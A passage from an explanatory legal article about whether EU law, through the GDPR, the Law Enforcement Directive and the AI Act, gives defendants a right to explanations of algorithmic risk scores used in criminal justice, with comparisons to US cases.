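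Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know why.

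The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

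Under the ruling, a company that wants to protect trade secrets has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. A national law can't automatically bar access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The New York plaintiffs fought for the formula so that an expert could examine it, but in the Austrian case, handing over the formula wouldn't have satisfied the law, which gives people a right to an explanation of their individual result. That European right would have helped Rodríguez, who needed to know what his score would have been with a "no" to question 19. It wouldn't have helped the New York plaintiffs much, because it doesn't cover error rates or the comparison group.

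More importantly, this right doesn't directly apply to criminal courts. The GDPR excludes authorities that process data to prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. A separate Law Enforcement Directive covers them. Its right of access lets people see their data but omits the phrase "the logic involved". The directive does restrict decisions based solely on automated processing and requires at least a right to human intervention. A judge who decides after reading a score already provides human intervention, at least formally.

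A defence lawyer could try to narrow this gap with the court's 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21), also about credit. The court treated a score as an automated decision in itself if a lender draws strongly on it. It is uncertain whether the same reasoning applies to a judge who uses a risk score, particularly since evidence from American trials suggests that judges depart from recommendations quite often.

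### What the EU's AI Act adds

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. The ban doesn't entitle anyone to either kind of explanation, but a defendant could argue that a score is unlawful because the ban covers the tool that produced it.

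The Act classes tools that assess the risk of reoffending on a broader basis as high-risk when police, prosecutors, prisons or probation services use them. It does the same for systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. A tool like RisCanvi, which supports decisions by prison staff, is probably high-risk rather than banned. A one-page points table might be neither, because it isn't clear that such a simple calculation counts as an AI system under the Act.

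Developers of high-risk systems have to document how they built and tested them, including their accuracy, and give users instructions that describe their limits. This systemic explanation goes mainly to regulators and the authority that uses the tool. Law enforcement systems are registered in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. A defence lawyer in Idaho can ask for the validation data, while a European lawyer would probably have to persuade a court to obtain them.

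Article 86 gives the defendant the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation if an authority bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal effects that he considers harmful to his fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

This is an individual explanation and, unlike the credit ruling, it covers the decision as well as the score. A judge would have to say what part the score played, much as Justice Abrahamson wanted. But the text doesn't expressly require anyone to disclose the weights or rerun the score with corrected answers. An authority might write only that "the high score was one factor, along with the seriousness of the charge", which would leave a clerk's mistake undiscovered. EU or national law can also make exceptions.

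Defendants may have to wait for these protections. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as criminal justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the high-risk list, so lawyers could dispute whether anyone can use it before December 2027.
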